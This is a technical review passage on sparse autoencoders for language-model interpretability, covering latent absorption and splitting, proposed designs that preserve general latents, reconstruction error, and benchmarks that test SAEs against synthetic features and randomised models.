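A small calculation shows why training produces such gaps. Suppose a model has a general feature f₁ ("starts with S") and a specific feature f₂ ("short"), with perpendicular directions of length 1, and f₂ is present only when f₁ is. f₁ is present alone on 8% of inputs, both are present on 2%, and neither is present on the other 90%. Each feature has strength 1 when present.

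One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other keeps the general latent, which stands for f₁, but replaces the latent for f₂ with one that points halfway between f₁ and f₂, along (f₁ + f₂)/√2. At strength √2, this latent rebuilds f₁ + f₂ on its own, so the general latent can stay off. The table gives the two entries of the code under each dictionary, with the general latent's entry first.

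| Features present | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Absorbing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 8% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| General and specific | 2% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither | 90% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Average L1 penalty** | | **0.120** | **0.108** |

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values in the code. It averages 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.120 for separate latents and 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.108 for the absorbing pair. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but absorption reduces the penalty by about a tenth. It also means that the general latent fails to fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain its feature.

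A standard encoder can produce this gap. The general latent only has to subtract the activation along f₂ from the activation along f₁, which gives 1 when the general feature is alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when both features are present.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction. Their proof lets the absorbing latent's direction be longer than 1, which would give 0.100 in this example instead of 0.108. Penalties on the number of active latents create the same incentive. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent.

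They also trained SAEs on artificial activations with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbing pair.

Absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength. Its latent still fired when the specific feature was present, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00. If the general feature was somewhat weaker than usual, at 0.75, the latent didn't fire at all. Absorption can therefore leave a general latent so close to its threshold that a small change in the activation stops it firing. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy.

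### Why "dog" and "labrador" can't coexist

The proof by Chanin and colleagues compares only dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't rule out a better dictionary outside that family that keeps the general latent intact. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. The theory covers dictionaries with an L1 penalty and nonnegative codes. It places no limits on the encoder, so the results describe what the training objective favours even with perfect inference.

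In words, the main condition says that whenever one latent is off, the others must still vary enough. How much is enough depends on the angles between their directions. For a pair of latents, let θ be the angle between them, z₂ the activation of the second latent and m its average. Looking only at inputs where the first latent is off, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

(z₂ − m) / m

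This condition is easy to satisfy if the two latents fire rarely and independently. When the first latent is off, the second is sometimes zero, which gives −1, and sometimes far above its average, which gives a value greater than 1, so the range includes every possible cosine.

Suppose the first latent stands for "dog" and the second for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the expression always equals −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general latent and a specific one with a different direction if the specific one fires only when the general one does.

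To see why, suppose such a dictionary existed. One could add a small amount ε of the "dog" direction to the "labrador" direction, and reduce the "dog" activation by ε times the "labrador" activation. The reconstruction would stay the same, and the "dog" activation would stay positive because "dog" is on whenever "labrador" is. After rescaling the "labrador" direction to length 1, the average penalty would fall by about ε(1 − cos θ)m, where θ is the angle between the two original directions and m is the average "labrador" activation. Any such dictionary can therefore be improved, unless the two directions are identical.

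The categories that survive don't overlap. In splitting, each breed gets its own latent and "dog" disappears. In absorption, "dog" remains but fires only for dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Dorrell argues that absorption is just splitting with one category reserved for everything left over.

A similar condition limits what an optimal dictionary can leave in the reconstruction error. Such a dictionary can omit a feature that varies widely while each latent is off. But if it has a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador", some of the "labrador" direction has to go into the "dog" latent, even if the model stores the two at right angles. A small dictionary can therefore get a general latent's direction wrong for the same kind of reason that a large one gets its firing wrong.

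### Splitting towards one latent per ray

Dorrell also shows that larger dictionaries lead to more splitting. If an activation is the sum of two perpendicular latents at strengths 3 and 4, its penalty is 7. A single latent pointing straight at that activation could rebuild it at strength 5, with a penalty of 5. Whenever two latents with different directions fire together, a latent dedicated to their sum would have a smaller penalty, so a dictionary of unlimited size would never use more than one latent at a time.

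Activations can share a dedicated latent only if they lie on the same ray, a straight line outwards from the SAE's bias vector. Splitting therefore continues towards one latent per ray. It can stop earlier, because a new latent lowers the loss only if some activation has a reconstruction error above a limit set by the penalty weight λ. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with room for 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

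Real activations presumably have far too many rays for any SAE to reach this limit. Dorrell's guarantee that training can't get stuck in a worse solution needs a dictionary of N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations, or about 500,000 latents for 1,000 activations. The argument is more useful for predicting how SAEs change as dictionaries grow. It suggests that Bricken and colleagues' conjecture was wrong for SAEs with an L1 penalty, because an unlimited dictionary would list the distinct activations in the data instead of the true features.

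Splitting doesn't require a hierarchy in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, where the clusters are the only features. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalty weights. Dorrell's argument would predict this, because points in a cluster lie in many slightly different directions.

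### Fourteen million pairs in GPT-2

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an ordinary SAE for GPT-2, using the kind of web text it was trained on. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs formed by 3,700 reasonably active latents violated the condition.

The test is easier to pass than one would expect from that number, because the condition depends on a latent's most extreme values. If "labrador" fires strongly even once while "dog" is off, a pair with perpendicular directions will pass, and real data will often contain such an exception. Passing also doesn't rule out absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, where the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, the two true features satisfied the condition, but the SAE still learned a partly absorbing pair.

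The test has some power, because the same SAE failed it on other data. English Wikipedia produced no violations among pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Activations from other layers of GPT-2 also produced violations, with more in layers further from the SAE's own. One latent that normally detects French loan words fires very widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for words like "as" fires. On code, a latent for stray spaces fires whenever a second latent does. That second latent responds to nested indentation in code and to islands and beaches in ordinary text.

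A latent's relationship to other latents, and even its apparent meaning, can therefore depend on the text. Dorrell suggests using the condition, which takes little compute to check, as a warning that an SAE no longer suits the data it is applied to. Because the pairwise test is lenient, a failure would be more informative than a pass.

Dorrell concludes that splitting is weak evidence about whether a language model represents hierarchies. A model might represent both "dog" and "labrador" and read each separately, but an optimal dictionary would still split or absorb them. Conversely, a neat family of breed latents is poor evidence that the model sorts dogs by breed. The theory assumes an L1 penalty and exact optimisation, so it may not apply in detail to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, but researchers have also found absorption in those designs.

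### SAEs designed to keep general latents

If the objective causes splitting and absorption, a different objective might prevent them. Matryoshka SAEs contain small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each inner dictionary has to rebuild the activation by itself. The smallest has no room for a "short" latent, so its S latent has to cover "short" too.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, propose adding a penalty that compares inputs with one another, whereas ordinary sparsity penalties treat each input separately. For each latent, the new penalty is the square root of the sum of its squared activations over a batch of inputs. In a batch of 100 inputs with the proportions used above, if the latents are separate, the general one fires at strength 1 on ten inputs and the specific one on two, for a total of √10 + √2 ≈ 4.58. With the absorbing pair, the general latent fires on eight inputs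 and the specific one fires at strength √2 on two, for a total of √8 + √4 ≈ 4.83, so separate latents now have the smaller penalty.

Jin and colleagues apply the penalty only to each latent and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, and multiply it by the squared cosine between the two, so perpendicular latents add nothing. They prove that the penalty discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked.

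*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the encoder. Training assigns some latents to a parent latent, and a child can fire only if its parent does. If "short" were assigned a parent, it could fire only alongside that parent, which rules out full absorption within the pair.

Both studies compared several designs. Jin and colleagues used 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with Batch TopK as their baseline. Batch TopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per input. Cao and colleagues used about 24,000 latents on GPT-2.

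| Design | Splitting and absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Lowest on Gemma 2 2B; well below TopK on GPT-2 | Worse than Batch TopK on Gemma 2 2B |
| Batch-wide penalty | Below Batch TopK, but above Matryoshka | About equal to Batch TopK |
| Tree | Well below TopK; similar to Matryoshka | Better than TopK and Matryoshka |
| Matching pursuit | Worse than TopK | Best on GPT-2 |

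Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. They reconstructed GPT-2's activations most accurately but did worst on splitting and absorption, so more accurate reconstruction doesn't by itself bring back general latents.

The gains for the other designs look real. Jin and colleagues repeated their main comparison with five random seeds and found similar benefits on two models with about eight billion parameters. However, when they strengthened the batch-wide penalty beyond the chosen level, absorption kept falling but reconstruction got worse. They also warn that the penalty might suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. Cao and colleagues report that many latents in Tree SAEs never fire.

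Matryoshka SAEs may also replace absorption with hedging. Shi and colleagues describe this problem, in which a dictionary with too few latents can merge features that tend to occur together. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small by design, so their general latents might be blends of such features. If so, a dictionary could have little absorption and still have the wrong general latents.

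Two latents can also fire like a parent and child when their meanings are unrelated. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" had a supposed child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The child fired only when the parent did, but the parent was barely active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to match a linear probe for the child's concept. Tree SAEs produced far more pairs that met both requirements than other designs did, but this is less impressive because Cao and colleagues designed them to meet those requirements.

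### Whether the probe's categories are the model's

These gains all depend on what counts as absorption. Shi and colleagues object that Chanin and colleagues' rates measure latents against supervised probes rather than the model's own units. A researcher decides that "starts with S" is a category, labels the words and trains a probe to find it. If the model stored the spelling of "short" as part of a single unit for that word, the "short" latent should include the S and the S latent should stay off.

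The intervention on "short" partly answers this objection. The probe learned its S direction from many words, and removing that direction from the "short" latent's contribution eliminated the latent's effect on the model's answer. This suggests that the model reads the letter from a direction that "short" shares with other S words. If so, the SAE has divided the information differently from the model. The evidence is strong, but it covers only one word in one SAE, on a task where the model is explicitly asked for the first letter.

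For most hierarchies, nobody has done a comparable experiment. A language model might represent "dog" as a feature that its later layers use for every breed, or it might learn facts about each breed separately and never use the general category. The Matryoshka and Tree designs would encourage a "dog" latent in both cases. Shi and colleagues point out that the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs supply a hierarchy in advance without showing that the model uses it. Distinguishing the two cases would require removing the shared "dog" direction from activations for many breeds and checking whether the model loses its general knowledge about dogs.

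## Measuring what the dictionary leaves out

Splitting and absorption affect how a dictionary divides the part of an activation that it can reconstruct. The rest, the reconstruction error e, still reaches the model's later layers. Researchers measure the error's importance either by its size or by how much removing it worsens the model's performance, and the two measures can differ widely.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

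The usual measure of size compares the error with how much the activations vary:

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over tokens.

To measure the effect on the model, researchers replace h with ĥ, run the remaining layers and see how much worse the model predicts the next word. They score predictions by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. They often turn the result into a percentage:

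loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when the activation is set to zero.

This percentage tends to make SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing an activation wrecks the model. If the loss is normally 2, and rises to 12 when the activation is zeroed and to 2.5 with the SAE, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. But a rise of 0.5 means the right word typically gets only 61% of its former probability. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4, with a 16-million-entry SAE inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

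An SAE can explain nearly all of an activation's variance and still lose information the model needs. Suppose one component of an activation has a standard deviation of 10 and no effect on the output. A second component is +1 when the next verb should be "are" and −1 when it should be "is", and both cases are equally common. An SAE that reconstructs only the first component explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99%, but a model given that reconstruction no longer has the information to choose the right verb.

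Real models contain components of both kinds. Shi and colleagues describe a direction that had the highest variance at its location in a network but no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. They also describe an experiment that isolated a small part of a model's representation of a concept, containing 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part for the corresponding part of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The experiment used a proprietary model, and nobody seems to have replicated it.

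Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the share of variance an SAE explains can be misleading. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. In the middle of Qwen 2.5 7B, these put about 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE that reconstructed only that direction would score about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

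The dominant direction also distorts tests that switch off one latent at a time. In five models, only 5–11% of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage reappeared in another training run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. Each run had rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of latents whose other components cancelled out, so removing one latent disrupted the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, at least 77% of the new top 50 reappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that recurring latents carry most of the useful signal. That may hold for the dictionary as a whole, but the few latents that look most important can be the least reproducible.

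Most of the public SAEs checked are less affected, often because their makers normalised the activations or removed extreme ones. In Gemma Scope, the unexplained share of variance is typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times as large outside the dominant direction as it is overall. In its successor, Gemma Scope 2, the ratio is about 2.

### A floor under the error

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), the founding study of SAE error, relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so its figures should be fairly safe from this problem. It measured how much of the error a linear regression could predict from the activation. If an SAE has never learned some direction, its error contains the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can compute.

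The regressions accounted for 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. They accounted for less of the variation in the error vector itself, between 15% and 72%, and the share was lower for larger dictionaries. Larger SAEs also mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did.

Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but this alone does not explain why the error is predictable. If the error were just the missing tenth of the activation, it would be easy to predict, but the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

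They then looked at how the error changes with dictionary size at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 60 active latents. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for a dictionary with n entries as

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

The table shows what this curve implies.

| Dictionary size | Unexplained variance | Amount above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% |
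| 131,072 | 25.1% | 6.5% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% | 0% |

Engels and colleagues divide the unexplained variance into three parts. The first shrinks as the dictionary grows, and they attribute it to absent features, which a larger SAE would learn. The second, nonlinear error, is what remains after adding the best linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction, and it stayed roughly constant across dictionary sizes. The rest is linear error. A linear regression can predict it, but the trend across dictionary sizes suggests that a larger dictionary wouldn't remove it.

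For an SAE with about 16,000 entries, the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error were about equal. Combined with the curve, this gives a rough breakdown of 12.5% of the variance for absent features, 3% for linear error and 15.5% for nonlinear error, so most of the floor would be nonlinear.

The floor is an extrapolation, and it may not be a fixed property of the model. Nonlinear error was smaller in SAEs with more active latents, so the floor depends on a sparsity level the researcher chooses. At some other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

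It's not clear what the nonlinear error consists of. Engels and colleagues argue that it contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. When they trained a new SAE on each, the one for nonlinear error explained 41% of the variance and the one for linear error explained 46%. The latents for nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and the SAE for nonlinear error evidently found some structure there.

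Gao and colleagues had already found a floor of this kind and suggested that activations contain an unstructured component. Shi and colleagues describe a test of this idea on random Gaussian data. The fitted exponent there implies that doubling the dictionary reduces the error by only about 3%, compared with 16% on GPT-2's activations. If part of an activation is spread over many directions, a sparse code can't capture that part with few active features, however well it is trained.

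The encoder seems to cause little of the error, at least when the dictionary is fixed. Engels and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an iterative method, using the same number of latents. This cut unexplained variance by 3–5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged. The test didn't cover training a better encoder together with its dictionary, which reduced the error for Nelson and colleagues.

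Training can also waste an SAE's capacity. Delisle and Tan found that, on tokens with massive activations, SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on the dominant direction. Handling that direction separately cut the rest of the error by 34% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 1–5% on the other models they tested.

### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

Engels and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error affects the model's next-word predictions by adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part is more than harmless noise.

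Researchers have disputed whether SAE errors do more damage than their size would suggest. Wes Gurnee (2024) found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors "pathological", and the result suggested that SAEs systematically lose the information that matters most for the model's predictions.

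Later work by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim replaced the random direction with the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and the effect disappeared. This seems a fairer comparison, because a random direction mostly points where activations rarely vary, and the model may be insensitive to it. So SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful for their size. But they do about as much damage as replacing part of one activation with part of another, so they may still contain information that matters to the model.

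Two studies also found that variance explained predicts behaviour poorly. *ReSAE* (2026) tested a new SAE design by replacing activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once. The new SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity level, but they preserved the model's predictions better when each layer's reconstruction came from the original activation. The best result was a loss of 2.398, against 2.260 for the unmodified model. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one location in Gemma 3 1B on three simple language tasks. Unexplained variance had correlations of only −0.12 to 0.03 with two measures of the error in predicting the model's behaviour by combining the effects of latents.

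### Narrower dictionaries

A general dictionary can be incomplete because the world contains too many things. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but that researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in a dictionary with 34 million entries.

O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions and answers, mostly from medical exams. Their SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size and recovered more of the loss. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, where a Gemma Scope SAE had latents for words like "often" and "used".

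A linear regression could predict less of the remaining error. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their SAEs capture most of the linear structure and leave a smaller, more purely nonlinear remainder. The total error clearly shrank, but the nonlinear part may not have. They describe it as smaller, but also report that it was a higher share of the activations' variance than in Gemma Scope, which would make it larger. Either way, the improvement seems to come mainly from features that the general dictionary had no room for.

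This is good evidence that some of a general SAE's error comes from limited capacity. O'Neill and colleagues go further and argue that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features needed for a domain. But there is still a nonlinear remainder, so their conclusion follows only if the model uses nothing in it.

### Causes that no latent describes

Reconstruction error is strong evidence that current dictionaries are incomplete, but much weaker evidence that the latents they contain are wrong. A dictionary could miss a fifth of the variance and still have the right direction and firing rule for every latent. However, Dorrell's condition on residuals shows that omitting a feature can sometimes distort a latent that remains. Low error wouldn't prove the latents right either, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found good reconstruction even in SAEs with some weights frozen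 at random values.

Incompleteness is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a particular output. Suppose a later layer chooses between "are" and "is" by measuring the activation along a direction w, and picks "are" if the result is positive. The measurement is the sum of a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error:

w · h = w · ĥ + w · e

If the reconstruction contributes +0.4 and the error contributes −1.0, the model outputs "is". Someone using only the latents would predict "are", and might have a plausible explanation for it. The error can determine the output even if it is a small part of the activation, because only its component along w affects the choice between the two words.

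Some methods for tracing a model's computation keep the error as a separate term, which makes its influence visible. Shi and colleagues describe a study that applied a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents to an 18-layer model. This kind of transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of several layers. Researchers traced paths from the input to the output and weighted them by strength. Paths through error terms made up 39% of the total, and 63% when each layer had its own dictionary. These figures show how often an explanation would have to pass through something without a label. They don't measure the share of behaviour left unexplained, because a single error term puts a whole path in this category, and longer paths are more likely to include one.

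### When an edit moves content into the error

Reconstruction error could also explain latent fragility. When an edit pushes a latent's score just below its threshold, the latent stops adding its direction to the reconstruction. Unless other latents take over, nearly all of that content moves into the error. The activation has barely changed, so later layers can still use the property and the model may behave as before, even though the property would seem to be gone to someone looking only at the latents.

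To test for this, one could take a direction v that represents the property, such as a linear probe's weight vector, and measure v · ĥ and v · e before and after the edit. If the first fell and the second rose by the same amount, the content would have moved from the latents into the error. If their sum fell, the model's own representation would have changed. Li and colleagues already had suitable probes, but they applied them to the whole activation. Their definition of robustness also covers only the path from text to latents, so it doesn't account for content that ends up in the error.

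No published study appears to have measured this shift. The closest is *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), in which Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories without typos and then gave it stories with typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more latents fired over the course of a story. The researchers also used a score that adds the scaled reconstruction error to the strength of the active latents, weighting rare ones more heavily. This score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half the words had typos.

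Suresh and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the text is unfamiliar to the model, which is plausible. But a single score can't show how much of the rise came from the error. Even separate totals for the latents and the error wouldn't show whether content had moved from the latents to the error, because typos could also add new content to both.

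## Testing dictionaries against known answers and random baselines

Researchers can't check an SAE's latents against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of those features. They can instead train an SAE on artificial activations built from features they chose themselves and see whether it finds them, which shows how well an SAE works when its assumptions hold. They can also run the usual tests on an SAE that had little chance to learn anything meaningful, to see whether a good score is evidence that an SAE has learned something meaningful.

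*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead fish, treats the second method as a hypothesis test. One applies the interpretability method to B randomised networks as well as the real one and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If four of 99 randomised networks match the real one, p is 0.05. With only three randomised networks, p can't fall below 0.25.

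### 3,200 known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, uses both methods. For the synthetic test, they drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, to match the synthetic data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

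When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Batch TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the rarest features appeared about three times in a million activations and the most common ones 6% of the time. TopK then recovered 43% of the features. The other three designs found the most common features but missed nearly all the rest, recovering 7–9% overall while explaining 71% of the variance.

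These figures come from a revised version of the study. The main text of the first version covered only Batch TopK and JumpReLU, and concluded that SAEs fail at their core task. TopK's success makes that conclusion too broad. The features could be found, so the other designs must have failed because of how they work or how they were trained.

It's not obvious why TopK did so much better than Batch TopK. Batch TopK should have suited the data better because it lets the number of active latents vary, and the number of active features varied between activations, usually from about 15 to 25. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that SAEs learn the correct features only when the number of active latents is set correctly, and that most SAEs in use have too few. Here the number was right on average for all four designs, so a correct average is not enough to make an SAE learn the correct features.

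The test also packs unusually many features into its dimensions. By the rough formula behind Barin-Pacela and colleagues' estimates, even a good nonlinear method needs about 100 dimensions to identify 20 active features out of 3,200, and the data had exactly 100. This makes TopK's result more impressive. Real activations probably leave more room, so the other designs' failure here is a less reliable guide to how they do on language models.

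### Synthetic data with hierarchies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, gave the features more room but a more complicated structure. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a child can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together. Features also vary in frequency, and some tend to occur together.

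No SAE design recovered the features fully. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computed an F1 score, which is high only if the detector rarely misses the feature and rarely fires without it. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97. So the activations contained information that linear probes could detect more accurately than the SAEs' latents did.

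The experiment's design caused part of this gap. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think real SAEs are also too small for their models. Training rewards a dictionary that small for blending features, so the experiment doesn't show how well a large enough one would do.

Matching pursuit SAEs again explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance and recovered the features even less well. The SAEs seem to have used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction. This directly shows that a lower reconstruction error can come with worse latents.

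Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, and TopK came first again. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for Batch TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka came last in this study and first in the other, which didn't include TopK. The studies measured recovery differently and used different settings, so it is too early to say which design is best.

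### SAEs with random parts

For their null controls, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three versions that had a random component:

- Frozen decoder: each latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only when and how strongly it fires.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.
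- Soft-frozen decoder: each latent starts with a random direction, which may move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting point stays at or above 0.8. This allows a turn of about 37°.

They ran three kinds of test: automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other text, and uses it as a classifier. Causal editing is meant to change one fact and nothing else. For example, it replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model outputs Japan as the city's country but still outputs French as its language.

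The headline scores for the best frozen version and the ordinary SAE are close: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing (where guessing would score 0.50), and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the frozen scores don't all come from the same version. The table gives more detail for Batch TopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
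|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matches the trained SAE on everything. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing. With only three training runs per version, the tests may have missed real differences in some of the other 19.

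The editing scores from the other two settings are uninformative. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, nearly every version, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

It also matters how random the soft-frozen version really is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 latents is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a latent doesn't have to match a feature closely to be useful. If f is a feature's direction and s is the latent's random starting direction, at right angles to f, the latent can move to

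d = 0.8s + 0.6f

This gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in a space of that size. Its encoder is also free to learn exactly when the feature is present. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore limited in what it can learn, but it still learns something.

Tightening the limit to 0.95, which caps that similarity at 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. So scores on these tests depend only weakly on how far a latent's direction can move.

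Interpretability and probing depend on when latents fire, so the frozen encoder is the fairest control for them. It did clearly worse on interpretability, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. It came closer on probing, perhaps because, among 73,728 random latents, some are bound to track a concept like sentiment by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence supports that. Their conclusion about TopK goes too far, however. Because frozen TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on real activations, the researchers infer that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the set-up was simple. But if these scores can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, the similar scores can't show that trained TopK SAEs failed to recover them from real activations.

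### SAEs trained on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained TopK SAEs on the original and randomised models, and had another language model describe 100 latents from each SAE.

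For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained one-layer models from random ones.

A random network can produce readable latents because its input is text. The word "river" gets the same embedding each time, and random layers carry that pattern forward. If an embedding is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse code with different directions. An SAE can recover this code even though the network has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

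Latents in randomised models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas those in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract features. The interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference, because a description of a single-token latent, such as "the word 'river'", can be perfectly accurate. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

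Other measures do separate trained models from randomised ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most recurring latents disappeared when they randomised GPT-2. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, compared SAEs from trained and randomised versions of Pythia-1B. Those from the trained model did much better on sparse probing but only slightly better on interpretability. They did worse on targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether switching off the latents for one category leaves related categories alone.

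*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps explain the mixed results by running versions of three of these tests on synthetic data. Sparse probing was the most informative. Its scores rose with the accuracy of an SAE's directions (rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9). But with 16 latents per probe, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on detecting single features, even though the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

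At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation did not correlate with the accuracy of the directions. A third test measures how well switching off latents removes a bias from a classifier, such as a tendency to treat all doctors as men. A perfect dictionary did worse on this test than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SAEs from the trained Pythia-1B had done much better on it than those from the random model, so the test can distinguish a trained model from a random one and still be unreliable for judging which dictionary is correct.

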